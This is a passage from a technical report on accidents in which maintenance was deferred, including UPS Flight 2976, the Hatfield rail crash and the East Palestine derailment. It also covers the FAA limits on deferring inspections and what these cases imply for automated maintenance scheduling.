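| 8,663 | Broken race, August 2007 |
| 11,172 | Bearing failure, October 2008 |
| 13,650 | Bearing failure, February 2009 |
| 19,900 | First lug inspection under the original limit |
| 21,043 | Crash of Flight 2976 |
| 29,260 | First lug inspection under the revised limit |

Under the original limit, mechanics would have had to inspect the lugs on the UPS aircraft at least 1,143 cycles before it crashed. They might have found cracks, but the NTSB has not determined how large the cracks were by then. The original limit would not have protected the fleet reliably, because the aircraft with the cracked lug in 2007 had flown less than a third of the cycles allowed before its first lug inspection.

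### Ten failures and who knew about them

The NTSB found ten earlier failures of these bearings. Operators had reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two to both. They had reported one, on a FedEx aircraft in December 2022, to neither.

Important details were also lost in the reporting. In 2002, in the first case Boeing knew about, a broken race had bent a lug, which was evidence that a bearing failure could damage a critical part next to it. Investigators found no sign that Boeing had put this case through its formal safety process. Boeing did so with the 2007 case, but concluded that a bearing failure would not make the lug joint fail, because one lug would hold if the other broke. Melanie Violette, a technical adviser at the FAA, testified that the information about an actual crack in the lug had not reached the process shared with the regulator. With that information,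 Violette said, the decision "might very well have been different".

Airlines received even less information. Boeing's first service letter, in 2008, described a single incident and left out the cracked lug. The 2011 letter covered more cases but again did not mention damage to the lugs. UPS reviewed both and decided it did not need to do more.

The warning signs are much easier to pick out after a crash. Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 such reports a year. Roughly half concern possible safety issues, and only 50 to 100 lead to airworthiness directives. Analysts have to choose among the reports without knowing which part will fail next. This makes the missing detail about the lug more important, since it could have led to a directive.

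### What UPS, Boeing and the FAA have argued

UPS has said that it relied on Boeing. In its submission to the NTSB, the company pointed out that Boeing had added the improved bearing check to the maintenance manual but never to the federally approved schedule that would have made it compulsory, and cited Boeing's conclusion that the problem did not threaten safe flight, according to Insurance Journal's *UPS Never Required Detailed Inspection of Part That Failed in Louisville Crash* (2026). Chris Hentz, a vice president at STE San Antonio Aerospace, which maintained the aircraft, said that UPS had required mechanics to check for corrosion but not for signs of bearing failure. Insurance Journal (2026) reported at the time of the hearing that mechanics had told investigators they did not know about the 2011 letter.

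Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged they had misunderstood the risk. Boeing no longer has its analysis of the 2002 failure, and its witnesses could not explain why the company had put some cases through its safety process and not others. Scott Hirsch, its senior director of fleet operations, said all of the incidents behind the 2011 letter would be reportable today. Justin Konopaske, another Boeing manager, said the company should have told the FAA about the failures when it asked for the higher threshold.

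An FAA witness said that the agency relies on applicants for the data behind such requests. Homendy challenged this, asking why the FAA had accepted certification data from the 1980s without requesting more when it knew about the service letter and two of the failures. AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design* reports FAA testimony on the original classification. A witness said that a broken bearing does not directly break the lugs but appears to reduce their resistance to fatigue, "and therefore it should be considered a PSE" (principal structural element).

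Jeff Guzzetti, a former investigator for the NTSB and the FAA, thinks Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance company all contributed. Greg Raiff, who owns aviation maintenance companies, defended UPS, arguing that an airline should not be expected to reinvent a manufacturer's inspection programme. UPS probably could not have done so with the information in the letters, but it could have adopted the new manual check at little risk.

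The MD-11 returned to service in May 2026 under a stricter limit. UPS had retired its fleet by then, but FedEx and any other operators must now replace the redesigned bearing every 4,000 cycles, about two-thirds of the age at which the earliest of the five listed failures occurred. Replacing the bearing on a fixed schedule also removes the need for a mechanic to notice a crack that may not be visible.

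### A loosened limit and a missing one

Alaska loosened the inspection limits on a part known to need checking. The bearing in the UPS aircraft never had a strict limit, because engineers had classed its failure as non-catastrophic. Boeing and the FAA also loosened the limit on the UPS aircraft's lugs, but inspections under that limit came too late in the aircraft's life to catch the early bearing failures.

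A safety envelope can guard against stretched inspection intervals by fixing a maximum and requiring new evidence before anyone changes it. Inspections that were never required are harder to address, because an envelope covers only the parts someone has included. A scheduler that sorted tasks by official class would have treated replacing the MD-11 bearing as optional work and timed it by cost.

Nowlan and Heap's rule that a failure counts as critical until somebody proves otherwise might not have helped, because Boeing thought it had that proof in its analysis showing that one lug would hold. A more useful safeguard would be to reopen a part's classification whenever its failure damages a critical part, and to treat it as critical in the meantime. Under that safeguard, the classification of the MD-11 part would have been reopened in 2002.

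Both cases also suggest that outside approval is not a sufficient safeguard. Alaska's longer intervals and Boeing's higher threshold needed FAA approval, and the FAA granted it each time. For Alaska's 1996 extension, it had records from five aircraft and a manufacturer's recommendation. In the MD-11 case, it had a calculation that did not account for the failures. A regulator that sees only the applicant's evidence can enforce the approval procedure without testing whether the new limit is safe. Direct access to failure reports from every operator would help, provided that operators file them.

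### The stretched intervals that nobody investigates

Investigators examine inspection intervals after a crash but rarely examine those that airlines lengthened without harm, so accident reports cannot show how often longer intervals are dangerous. The reports would be the same even if 1,000 similar extensions had ended harmlessly for each one that contributed to a crash.

The Alaska case hints at this. Only one operator of the DC-9 and its descendants checked for wear less often than Alaska Airlines, and the NTSB's letter mentions no crash at that operator. It may have greased its jackscrews better or been lucky. The NTSB blamed both the long interval and poor greasing for the Alaska crash, and one crash is not enough to separate their effects.

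A lack of crashes can also be misleading. After the Louisville accident, UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s and found broken races on three of them. Before the crash, those three aircraft would have counted as evidence that the schedule worked. This one targeted inspection of a single airline's fleet found nearly a third as many failures as the NTSB could find in the previous 23 years of records from all operators.

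The ten earlier failures had also ended without a crash, which may have seemed reassuring. But if each broken race had a one-in-four chance of bringing down an aircraft, there would still be about a 6% chance of ten failures without a crash. The record is even less reassuring than this calculation suggests, because mechanics found those broken races and could replace them before they did more damage.

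To estimate the risk of longer intervals, researchers would need a list of every interval extension that airlines had made for critical tasks, with the defects found before and after each one. The review of lengthened intervals that the NTSB requested in 2003 could have been a start, because it would have included extensions that caused no accident.

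## Rail accidents in which a known or measurable defect was left in service

In two railway derailments, somebody had already found the defect or an instrument had measured it, whereas in both air accidents nobody had inspected the failing joint for more than two years. At Hatfield in England, engineers knew that a rail was cracked and let trains keep crossing it at 115 mph. Near East Palestine, Ohio, a trackside detector picked up an overheating wheel bearing, but the reading was below the level at which the railway would stop a train.

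### The cracked rail at Hatfield

On October 17, 2000, an express train from London to Leeds derailed on a curve south of Hatfield station. Four people died and more than 70 were injured. The official inquiry's 2006 final report, quoted in Kemp's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*, concluded that the outer rail of the curve broke into fragments because it already contained many fatigue cracks. Investigators collected more than 300 pieces, according to BreakingNews.ie.

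The cracks were gauge corner cracks. The gauge corner is the upper inside edge of a rail, and on the outer rail of a curve, wheels press hardest there. Each wheel rests on a very small patch of steel. Kemp explains that the damage depends on the pressure in that patch, the forces along the rail from accelerating, braking and steering, and the number of wheels that pass. Small cracks form at the surface and spread at a shallow angle, and some eventually turn downwards. Trains can often cross a single clean break, but a rail with cracks along its length may shatter.

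Accounts differ on how long the railway had known about the cracks before the Hatfield crash. Rail Magazine's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era* puts the discovery 11 months before the crash, and a BBC News report from July 2006 puts it at 21 months. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Hatfield report* says that an industry inquiry found evidence that Railtrack, the private company that owned the track, had known of cracks for two years. These figures may refer to different events, such as the first sign of cracking and the decision to replace the rail. Even 11 months was plenty of time to slow the trains.

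The most detailed account of what happened in between comes second-hand from the World Socialist Web Site (2001), a partisan outlet, which summarised a draft of the industry inquiry leaked to the Financial Times. According to its summary, ultrasonic tests every three months showed serious fatigue, and somebody proposed replacing the rail within six months. The rail was ground smooth instead. Grinding removes shallow cracks along with the surface metal but leaves deep ones in place.

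BBC News reported that a new rail lay beside the track for six months. Rail Magazine blames the delay on the work's lack of priority, and *Remembering Hatfield*, by the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, says that the replacement was scheduled months too late. None of these accounts explains step by step why each date slipped.

More inspection would probably have made little difference. BreakingNews.ie reports that someone looked at the rail in the week before the crash. It also reports that Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that Railtrack's ultrasonic methods did not seem to have been designed for this kind of crack. The tests may therefore have understated the damage, but the railway already knew enough about it that it had ordered a new rail.

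### Why trains kept running at full speed

Railtrack could have imposed a speed limit while it waited for the replacement, and the World Socialist Web Site reports that the company admitted it should have. It is less clear why nobody did, but Kemp's quotations from the official report suggest part of the reason.

A letter of December 1999, ten months before the Hatfield crash, warned that Railtrack's specification for the line was not enough to guard against the type of rail fatigue that caused it. When a specification does not cover a defect, someone has to judge how to respond, and Railtrack was short of people who could. It had passed much of British Rail's engineering knowledge to contractors when the railway was privatised. The manager responsible for quality standards in the area told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety", although the job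 description asked for excellent knowledge of railway engineering safety.

The other possible explanation is financial. Railtrack paid train companies when its network performed badly, so a speed limit or a closure for repairs cost it money immediately, while leaving a cracked rail in place cost nothing until the rail broke. In January 2001 Railway Gazette reported that Railtrack expected these payments to rise by about £50 million because of poor train performance, excluding the effects of gauge corner cracking. That increase was about 14 times the £3.5 million a court later fined the company over Hatfield.

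This shows that Railtrack had a reason to avoid delays, but not that the payments decided what happened to this rail. The underlying causes that Kemp quotes from the official inquiry are that Balfour Beatty, the maintenance contractor, failed to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail, and that Railtrack failed to manage Balfour Beatty. These findings support a charge of neglect more directly than one of cost-driven deferral.

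Kemp thinks the inquiry focused on the wrong causes. He argues that the privatised railway needed far more maintenance than anyone had planned or budgeted for with Balfour Beatty, and that Railtrack had neither the money nor the expertise to change its approach. Its successor, Network Rail, replaced and ground rails much more intensively, but needed a 200% increase in subsidy. Kemp also argues that rail fatigue was the unintended, combined result of reasonable decisions about wheels, suspension and cost by train designers, track managers, safety authorities and the government. His argument resembles Rasmussen's account of drift, and both are interpretations. A shortage of money might explain a late replacement, but it is a less convincing explanation for the missing speed limit, which would have needed no machinery or new rail.

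Balfour Beatty pleaded guilty to breaching health and safety law, and a jury convicted Network Rail, which had inherited Railtrack's liabilities. The Court of Appeal later cut Balfour Beatty's fine from £10 million to £7.5 million because it was much larger than Railtrack's (Taylor, 2006, *Company's rail crash fine reduced to £7.5m*). The judge dismissed all the manslaughter charges against executives.

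### Waiting with protection and without it

A speed limit on the curve would have reduced the forces on the defective rail and made a derailment less violent, since a train at half the speed has a quarter of the kinetic energy. Even with the defect still in place, deferring the work for the same number of months would have carried much less risk.

A protective measure also changes the cost of delaying a repair. Suppose a speed limit costs a track owner £4,000 a day in payments to train companies, and bringing a rail replacement forward costs an extra £100,000. With the limit in force, early replacement pays for itself after 25 days, so a program that minimises cost will tend to schedule the work soon. Without the limit, the program counts only the £100,000 and leaves the rail in place. The speed limit makes delay cost money from the first day, long before anyone can estimate the chance of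 a derailment.

Aviation follows a similar principle when it allows aircraft to fly with known faults for a limited time. At Hatfield, the railway knew about the defect and intended to repair it, but placed no conditions on delaying the repair.

### The restrictions that followed

After the crash, Railtrack did not know how many other rails were in the same state. Two days later it imposed 81 emergency speed restrictions on main lines, according to Railway Gazette. By November 23 restrictions covered nearly 700 km of track, on a network of 16,666 route-km. On January 5, 2001, they still covered 402 km, at 421 locations. By the middle of that month the company had relaid about 440 km of rail on plain line.

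According to a commentary in Passenger Transport, people thought the speed restrictions covered too much of the network and were too slow. The restrictions also had a safety drawback, because passengers who switched to driving faced a higher risk per mile. But Railtrack had few better options by then, because it could not reliably tell dangerous rails from merely worn ones. It was in the same position as the airline with faulty sensors in the earlier example, which discovers that most of its fleet is overdue at once.

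Railtrack then issued instructions, which it had previously lacked, that based the required action on how badly a rail was cracked. Engineers who found a crack no longer had to decide whether it was serious enough to slow the trains. The required actions included speed restrictions, ultrasonic examination, grinding and renewal, according to a High Court judgment published by The National Archives.

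The new instructions led to a commercial dispute. GNER, the company whose train had crashed, argued that they counted as a "Network Change", a contractual term for alterations that could entitle a train company to compensation. It also alleged that Railtrack had made the network unsafe before the crash by changing how it maintained the track, according to a ruling by the Access Disputes Committee. Where separate companies run the track and the trains under contract, a track owner that adopts a stricter safety limit may have to compensate its own customers, which gives it a reason to delay.

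British railways have since also tied actions to automatic alarms. Hazell, writing in Rail Engineer, describes trackside equipment that measures how hard each wheel strikes the rail. When a reading is too high, the operator inspects the train, slows it or takes it out of service. Hazell credits the equipment and its associated controls with an early reduction in rail breaks.

### The hot bearing at East Palestine

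On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed at East Palestine after a wheel bearing overheated and failed. Nobody died in the derailment, but officials later blew open five tank cars of vinyl chloride and burned the contents. The NTSB found that this decision was wrong.

Railways use trackside hot bearing detectors to look for failing bearings. The detectors measure the temperature of each passing bearing and compare it with that of the surrounding air. A healthy bearing is typically 20–25°F warmer than the air, according to *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ 2023 1813* (2024) by the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the American rail safety regulator.

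Three detectors recorded the bearing getting hotter in the last 30 miles.

| Detector | Distance from the previous detector listed | Reading above air temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebring | – | 38°F | None |
| Salem | About 11 miles | 103°F | Low-priority alert to a company office |
| East Palestine | About 19 miles | 253°F | Alarm by radio to the crew |

Under Norfolk Southern's own thresholds, the crew had to stop and inspect the train if a bearing was 170°F above the air temperature, or at least 115°F hotter than the bearing at the other end of the same axle. If a bearing was more than 200°F above the air temperature, they had to remove the car from the train. At Salem the bearing was about 80 degrees hotter than normal, but at 103°F above the air temperature it was 67 degrees below the first threshold. It could have met the 115°F threshold only if the opposite bearing had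 been colder than the air.

The Salem alert therefore went to staff at a detector-monitoring desk, who did not warn the crew before the derailment. According to Progressive Railroading, the FRA found that Norfolk Southern's procedures, and inadequate staffing for passing detector information to crews, may have contributed to the accident. The East Palestine detector's alarm reached the crew at once, but too late for them to stop before the bearing failed. The engineer was already braking for an expected red signal when it sounded.

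The bearing was in far worse condition at Salem than the detector's temperature reading suggested. Surveillance footage showed a fire under the car as the train went through the town, and NTSB investigators said the detector there had not measured the temperature accurately (Fortune, 2024). A detector measures the temperature of the outside of a bearing, while the damage and much of the heat are inside.

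### What the threshold decided

Of the four accidents, this one is the closest to a delegated maintenance decision, although no scheduling program was involved. A threshold in an automated system determined whether anyone had to look at the bearing. Staff at the desk could have intervened, but the train kept going if none of them responded, so silence counted as approval in the terms used earlier for degrees of automation.

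Each detector serves as an inspection, and the distance to the next one is the inspection interval. When a reading is below the stopping threshold, the railway puts off a closer look until at least the next detector. At the line's speed limit of 50 mph, a train would cover the 19 miles after Salem in about 23 minutes. That is a short deferral, but the warning period of a burning bearing is also short.

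The earlier formula for a condition limit gives a lower threshold when detectors are farther apart. The reading rose by 65°F, to 103°F, in the roughly 11 miles between Sebring and Salem, or about 6°F per mile. At that rate, it would rise about another 112°F over the next 19 miles, to 215°F, which is above both of Norfolk Southern's temperature limits. Stopping the train before the bearing reached 200°F would have required a threshold of 88°F at Salem, with no allowance for measurement error.

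This calculation relies on hindsight because it uses the heating rate of a bearing known to have failed, whereas a railway has to set thresholds for all its bearings. The train had 149 cars with eight bearings each, so 11 detectors would take about 13,000 readings in one trip. If one healthy reading in 100,000 set off an alarm, a train like this would stop needlessly about once every eight trips. A low threshold therefore adds safety risks as well as expense, because stopped trains block road crossings and crew members have to walk beside the track, often in the dark.

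The railway had options between stopping the train and doing nothing. After a reading like the one at Salem, it could have required the crew to slow down or the desk to call them within a few minutes. It could also have compared successive readings, since a bearing that warms by 65 degrees in 11 miles is more worrying than one that stays at the same high temperature all day. Any of these measures would have produced false alarms, but they would have been less disruptive than a full stop. It is uncertain whether slowing the train at Salem would have saved it, because the bearing was already burning.

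### Thresholds since the derailment

The NTSB's *Recommendation Report* (2025) lists, among other safety problems, the failure of trackside systems to diagnose the hot bearing in time to prevent a derailment. The board asked the FRA to commission research on bearing-defect detection and then to regulate both the detection and how railways respond to alerts. It was still tracking the status of its recommendations in February 2025.

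By then, American railways had voluntarily agreed to space detectors an average of 15 miles apart and to stop trains when a bearing was 170°F above the air temperature. Fortune reported that neither change would probably have prevented this derailment. Norfolk Southern already used the 170°F threshold, and the reading at Salem was well below it. The spacing target might not have helped either, because the gaps of 11 and 19 miles before East Palestine already averaged 15.

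A maximum gap between detectors would have been stricter. If the reading rose evenly between Salem and East Palestine, it passed 170°F about 8 or 9 miles after Salem. A detector 10 miles after Salem would then have triggered a stop order 9 miles before East Palestine. This estimate is rough because a failing bearing may not heat evenly.

When the FRA published its report in July 2024, it did not regulate where railways put these detectors or how they installed, operated and maintained them, unless a detector was connected to the signalling system. The agency said it would "aggressively" use its existing authority on the subject. It is unclear whether any binding federal threshold was in place by early December 2026, but at the time of the accident the company set its own thresholds and also bore the cost of every stop.

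### Attaching an action to a limit

Both railways had information of a kind that Alaska Airlines and UPS lacked. Hatfield's engineers had test results and a replacement rail, and Norfolk Southern had a reading four or five times the normal one. But neither had a rule that ensured protective action before the failure. A scheduler can repeat this mistake if its envelope specifies when to measure a part but not how to respond to the result. It would record a cracked rail, book the replacement for the cheapest available date and report that every inspection was on time.

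A limit in a safety envelope needs a required action, a deadline, and a default for when nobody responds. For a cracked rail, the rule could be that trains slow down on the day somebody finds the crack, and that the track closes if the new rail is not in place by a fixed date. The scheduler could still choose the cheapest night for the work, but the speed restriction would stay in place until the rail was replaced, even if the work was rebooked.

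Alarm thresholds need the same scrutiny as inspection intervals, because raising a threshold postpones work just as lengthening an interval does. Moving an inspection from March to September leaves a record of the delay, but raising an alarm from 90°F to 170°F removes an unknown number of inspections that nobody had yet scheduled, so the change may be harder to notice. An operator could identify those inspections by logging every reading that would have triggered the old threshold and tracking what happened to the part. Regulators will need such records as railways automate more of their measurements, including those of track shape and alignment.

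## The limits that aviation rules place on deferral

Airlines already plan maintenance inside something close to a safety envelope. They cannot loosen the strictest limits, and they can loosen others only under procedures the regulator has accepted. The table lists the American rules, strictest first.

| Limit | Who sets it | How far an airline can stretch it on its own authority |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness directive | The FAA | Not at all |
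| Airworthiness limitation | The manufacturer, with the regulator's approval | Not at all |
| Certification maintenance requirement | The manufacturer, with the regulator's approval | Not at all, or briefly if the requirement itself allows it |
| Safety task that stands in for a certification maintenance requirement | Industry, with the FAA's approval | Up to the interval that the aircraft's safety analysis needs |
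| Most other routine tasks | Industry, with the FAA's approval | No fixed maximum, if the FAA has accepted the airline's procedures |
| Repair deadline on the minimum equipment list | The airline, within an FAA master list | One extension, under conditions that the FAA sets |

### Dates that an airline cannot move

An airworthiness directive is a binding order from the FAA about a particular type of aircraft, engine or part. Some directives follow accidents. For example, the FAA issued one on jackscrews in 2000 after Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed.

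Airworthiness limitations are part of the aircraft's approved design. Meissner and colleagues explain that European rules require the manufacturer to list them in a separate section of the maintenance instructions. The section covers inspection intervals for safety-critical items, structures, wiring and fuel tanks, and the structure's maximum total flight hours or cycles. An airline that wants a longer interval has to wait for the manufacturer to persuade the regulator, as Boeing did with the inspection thresholds on the MD-11.

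A certification maintenance requirement is a task that keeps an aircraft's safety analysis valid. Before the aircraft enters service, its manufacturer has to show that dangerous combinations of failures are sufficiently unlikely, and their likelihood can depend on how often mechanics test a device that may fail unnoticed. The FAA's *Certification Maintenance Requirements* (2011) gives guidance on choosing and controlling these tasks so that they match the safety analysis's assumptions.

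Suppose a fire detector fails unnoticed once in 100,000 flight hours and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours. Each failure then goes undetected for an average of 500 hours, so the detector is dead 0.5% of the time. If an engine fire happens once in 10 million hours, a fire with a dead detector happens once in 2 billion hours. Doubling the interval between tests makes that once in 1 billion hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft would need more than 3,000 years to fly that many hours, so no airline could learn from its own records that the longer interval had doubled the risk. That is a good reason not to let airlines set such intervals themselves.

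### Routine tasks and the MSG-3 method

Most routine tasks come from MSG-3, a method named after the third task force of the industry's Maintenance Steering Group. It builds on Nowlan and Heap's work. Analysts sort each way a system can fail into one of five categories, according to whether the crew would notice the failure and what its consequences would be.

| Category | Would the crew notice? | Main consequence |
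|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | Safety |
| 6 | Yes | Operations, such as a delay |
| 7 | Yes | Cost |
| 8 | No | Safety |
| 9 | No | Operations or cost |

Analysts then choose a task and an interval. The lightest task is lubrication or topping up fluids. For a hidden failure, the task may be a simple test of whether the device works. Meissner and colleagues describe inspections that range from a look at arm's length to ultrasonic and other special methods. Analysts can also have a part overhauled or discarded at a set age. They can let a part run until it fails only if the failure does not threaten safety and its cost is tolerable.

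The FAA approves the resulting minimum tasks and intervals in the Maintenance Review Board Report. Airlines use this report as a basis for their own schedules, according to the FAA's *Maintenance Review Board Report Maintenance Type Board, and OEM/TCH Inspection Program Procedures* (2010).

The categories only weakly restrict deferral. An airline cannot use its own procedures to delete a task in category 5 or 8, but it can use them to lengthen the interval. Only the safety tasks that the report marks as standing in for a certification maintenance requirement have a maximum interval. For the rest, the ban on deletion gives weak protection because their intervals have no maximum. In the earlier cost model, a check every 10,000 hours for a defect with a 1,000-hour warning period prevented only a tenth of the failures.

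The method also relies on someone correctly judging the consequences of a failure, and the bearing on UPS Flight 2976 shows how that judgment can go wrong. The FAA now advises airlines not to rely exclusively on the manufacturer's choice of category.

### How an airline lengthens an interval

An American airline can either submit its maintenance intervals to the FAA for acceptance or ask the FAA to accept a set of procedures, called a reliability programme, and then change intervals itself. The FAA's *Reliability Program Methods* (Advisory Circular 120-17B, 2018, last edited July 2026) describes one acceptable way to run such a programme. Changes need no prior approval, although the FAA can review them afterwards and recommends discussing them with its inspector first. However, under a separate FAA notice, airlines must still submit revisions of their "time limitations document" for evaluation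 and acceptance, so they may have less freedom in practice than the circular suggests.

The airline sets its own standards for acceptable reliability and may choose them to suit its economic goals, but failures that directly affect safety are never acceptable. The airline then collects data, looks for the causes of any problems, and puts proposed changes to a board of experienced staff. The circular's main text sets neither a maximum increase nor a required sample size, because the FAA thinks no single formula would suit every task.

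FAA guidance specifies which checks count as evidence for changing a maintenance interval. An airline that performs a 7,500-hour task after 7,100 hours has used 94.7% of the interval, which the FAA calls the task yield. The checks in an analysis should have an average yield of at least 90%, and none should be below 80%. A check at 60% of the interval that finds no defect therefore doesn't support a longer interval. A defect found that early still counts, since it may mean that the current interval is too long.

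Under this rule, automated scheduling could let an airline collect evidence for a longer interval much faster. If planners usually did the 7,500-hour task at about 5,500 hours, none of their clean checks would qualify as evidence, but all of them would if a program booked every check at 7,500 hours.

The right evidence for a proposed interval depends on the task. For most systems, the FAA recommends looking mainly at failures and delays in service. Hidden failures do not show up this way, so for those the airline should use the results of the checks themselves or try the proposed interval on a sample. For lubrication, the FAA suggests sampling at the proposed interval, measuring how much lubricant is used, or looking at wear on dismantled parts. Alaska Airlines is not known to have had such evidence for its jackscrews.

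If the airline cites the manufacturer's revised intervals in support of longer ones, it also has to consider the revisions that shorten intervals or add tasks. But the timing of changes favours deferral. Longer intervals normally take effect as soon as the airline approves them, whereas a shorter one can wait until the next check at the old interval if the airline judges the problem not to be urgent. That wait could last two and a half years for the 7,500-hour task on an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year.

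The circular is linked to an investigation. According to the Aviation Suppliers Association's *Air Carrier Reliability Programs Update*, the NTSB criticised the FAA's oversight of one operator, then in 2009 recommended that the agency resolve differences between two of its maintenance circulars. The FAA then told a working group to review that recommendation along with the 1978 circular that the current one replaced.

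### Running one check late

Sometimes an airline needs more time for only one aircraft. The FAA's *OpSpec/MSpec D076, Short-Term Escalation Authorization* (2020) contains the template for authorising this. The notice was temporary, and the FAA planned to move its contents into standing guidance. An authorised airline may extend an interval by up to 10% or 500 hours, whichever is less. A 7,500-hour task could therefore run to 8,000 hours, and a 333-hour task to 366.

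An airline may extend a maintenance interval only because of an unforeseen situation, and technical analysis alone must justify the extra time. The airline may not use the extension to suit marketing or flight schedules, or to make up for poor maintenance. It also may not extend the interval for many aircraft at once, or do so repeatedly until it has in effect lengthened the interval for the fleet. In the earlier example, running every 333-hour check 10% late doubled the failure rate.

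These conditions come close to banning cost-driven deferral. Scheduling software should therefore treat the normal interval, without the extra 10%, as a hard constraint and leave any extension to an engineer who has a technical reason for it.

The extension does not apply to directives, airworthiness limitations, life limits or the repair deadlines in the minimum equipment list. It also does not apply to certification maintenance requirements unless the document that sets them allows an extension.

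### A defect from discovery to deadline

The minimum equipment list covers defects that have already been found. It names the items that may be broken while an aircraft keeps flying, with conditions and a deadline for each. A board of FAA specialists develops a master list for each aircraft type from the manufacturer's proposal. The airline writes its own list from the master list, and an FAA inspector approves it. The airline's list can be stricter than the master list but not looser.

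The minimum equipment list began as a relaxation of the rules, according to the FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023). The FAA had recognised that some flights could be safe with certain equipment out of order. An aircraft that will not fly in icing conditions, for example, does not need working de-icing equipment.

Suppose that at 10 a.m. on January 26 a mechanic records that an aircraft's distance measuring equipment, a navigation radio, has stopped working. If the radio is not on the airline's list, the aircraft must stay on the ground until mechanics repair the radio. If it is on the list, its entry gives the conditions for flying without it. For this radio, one example the FAA gives is staying below flight level 240, roughly 24,000 feet. For other items, mechanics may first have to lock a valve closed, or pilots may have to follow a special procedure.

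The entry also gives the repair category, which determines the deadline. The day of discovery does not count.

| Category | Time allowed | Deadline for a defect recorded on January 26 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item | Depends on the entry |
| B | 3 days | End of January 29 |
| C | 10 days | End of February 5 |
| D | 120 days | End of May 26, or May 25 in a leap year |

If the radio is in category C, the airline can repair it on any night that suits its timetable up to February 5. After that, the aircraft may not fly until the radio is repaired, unless the airline uses an extension. The FAA's authorisation sets conditions for a single extension, and its guidance covers any further extensions separately.

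Under the list, a condition applies from the first flight after a repair is deferred, and an aircraft that misses the repair deadline stops flying by default, two safeguards that were missing at Hatfield.

Scheduling software could still misuse the deadlines. The FAA wants airlines to make repairs at the earliest opportunity, but a program that minimises cost will schedule them for the last permitted night if that is cheapest. Counting in whole days also creates an incentive to record defects just after midnight. A category B defect recorded at 11:50 p.m. on January 26 is due by the end of January 29, but recording it 20 minutes later gives the airline another full day. An airline could check for this by looking for a cluster of entries just after midnight.

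Deadlines for single items also do not account for the combined risk of several deferrals. In Europe, EASA requires each master list to address multiple broken items and extensions of repair deadlines.

### When sensor data can replace a check

The rules described so far are based on a person inspecting the aircraft. The FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (Advisory Circular 43-218, 2022, with editorial changes in December 2025) covers the use of sensors and data analysis instead. Like the other circulars, it is guidance, but an airline needs formal FAA authorisation before it can use monitoring this way.

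An airline can rely on monitoring data alone to decide that a system is safe to operate only if the monitoring system is "certified for credit", meaning that the FAA has approved its design for maintenance credit. The airline must also specify the intended use in its maintenance programme and tell its FAA office at least 90 days in advance. It does not need permission to use monitoring for extra tasks that do not affect airworthiness, which include most optional predictive maintenance.

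Even with credit, software does not make the decision alone. Whoever uses the data to judge whether an aircraft is airworthy must have a mechanic's or repairman's certificate. Staff who use the data to adjust intervals for a whole fleet need training but may not need a certificate. The FAA reasons that these changes fall under the airline's own certificate.

The level of assurance depends on how serious a failure would be. If the monitoring meets a regulatory requirement, such as a directive, an airworthiness limitation or a certification maintenance requirement, the monitored system counts as "Critical" by default. This prevents a developer from replacing a mandatory check with a cheap sensor on the grounds that the check rarely finds anything.

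Monitoring cannot replace the inspection of a required inspection item, which is work that an inspector must examine because a mistake could endanger the aircraft. Sensor readings may be normal even when a mechanic has left out a fastener.

An airline may act before a part reaches the certified alert level. The FAA's example is a brake that triggers an alert when 2% of its wear remains. An airline might replace it at 5% to avoid a more expensive repair. Replacing the brake early is both cheaper and more cautious in this case, and software could choose any point above 2% without affecting the safety limit.

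Relaxing an alert level is harder than tightening it. An airline can relax the levels its maintenance programme relies on only for systems certified for credit, and only through the procedures in Advisory Circular 120-17B. The scheduler must therefore treat the 2% limit as fixed, though the airline can seek to change it with evidence.

When data are missing, the airline may have to return to the manual task. This reversion is less strict than the formula given earlier, because the manufacturer decides how much data an airline can lose before it has to act. The airline should detect any loss as early as possible and account for gaps before it uses fleet data to lengthen an interval. Some systems can store readings on board and send them later.

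The FAA relies on surveillance and reporting to find sensors that show a faulty part as healthy. Operators without a formal surveillance system should report any fault that the monitoring was certified to detect but missed, and any alarm that workshop tests did not confirm. But they can report a missed fault only if somebody finds it another way, which is less likely once the manual check is gone.

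### Why regulators have granted so little credit

Few monitoring systems have replaced scheduled checks on large aircraft. Meissner and colleagues name three cases in which companies sought or obtained approval for sensors to monitor structures. The cases involved Wi-Fi antenna installations, some fittings in the centre of the Boeing 737's wing, and the 737's aft pressure bulkhead, which seals the rear of the cabin. The technical details remain undisclosed, so other companies cannot copy the approach. Most other systems monitor non-critical equipment or help airlines avoid breakdowns, and some add work to the schedule instead of removing it.

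The review, written partly by industry staff, attributes the slow progress partly to the rules. Advisory Circular 43-218 lists the subjects an applicant has to cover, such as data transmission and ground computers, but leaves the manufacturer to work out what would be good enough. Papers from the international board that oversees MSG-3 require monitoring to be effective without defining how to measure effectiveness. The engineering body SAE recommends comparing a system with human inspectors but does not explain how to measure the system's performance. A company could spend years developing a sensor without knowing what evidence would satisfy the regulator.

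Helicopters have had detailed guidance for longer, but the FAA and EASA still exclude monitoring of helicopter functions whose failure could be catastrophic. More guidance would therefore not necessarily lead to credit for the most safety-critical checks.

Regulators have a strong case for caution because these systems are hard to test. Nobody can put real cracks into airliners in service to see whether a sensor finds them, and an airline can't easily show that a longer interval is safe without waiting for it to pass. Developers therefore rely heavily on simulations and small experiments, and assume that a model that predicts their results correctly will also work on a real aircraft. Failure data are scarce, and errors in a sensor, its data link and its software can compound.

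For the hypothetical part in the earlier sections, a single manual check found 80% of defects. To show with 95% confidence that a sensor does at least as well, engineers would need to see it catch 14 real defects without a miss, since a sensor that catches 80% of defects would do this only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). At one defect per million flight hours, a fleet of 100 aircraft would take about 47 years to produce 14 defects, while 5,000 aircraft flying at the same rate would take about a year.

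A sensor that replaces all three checks in a warning period has a harder target, because together they found 99.2% of defects. To prove that it matches that rate, the sensor would have to detect about 370 defects without a miss, which would take 25 years of data from 5,000 aircraft. Mechanics would also have to keep doing the manual checks throughout, because otherwise nobody would know what the sensor had missed.

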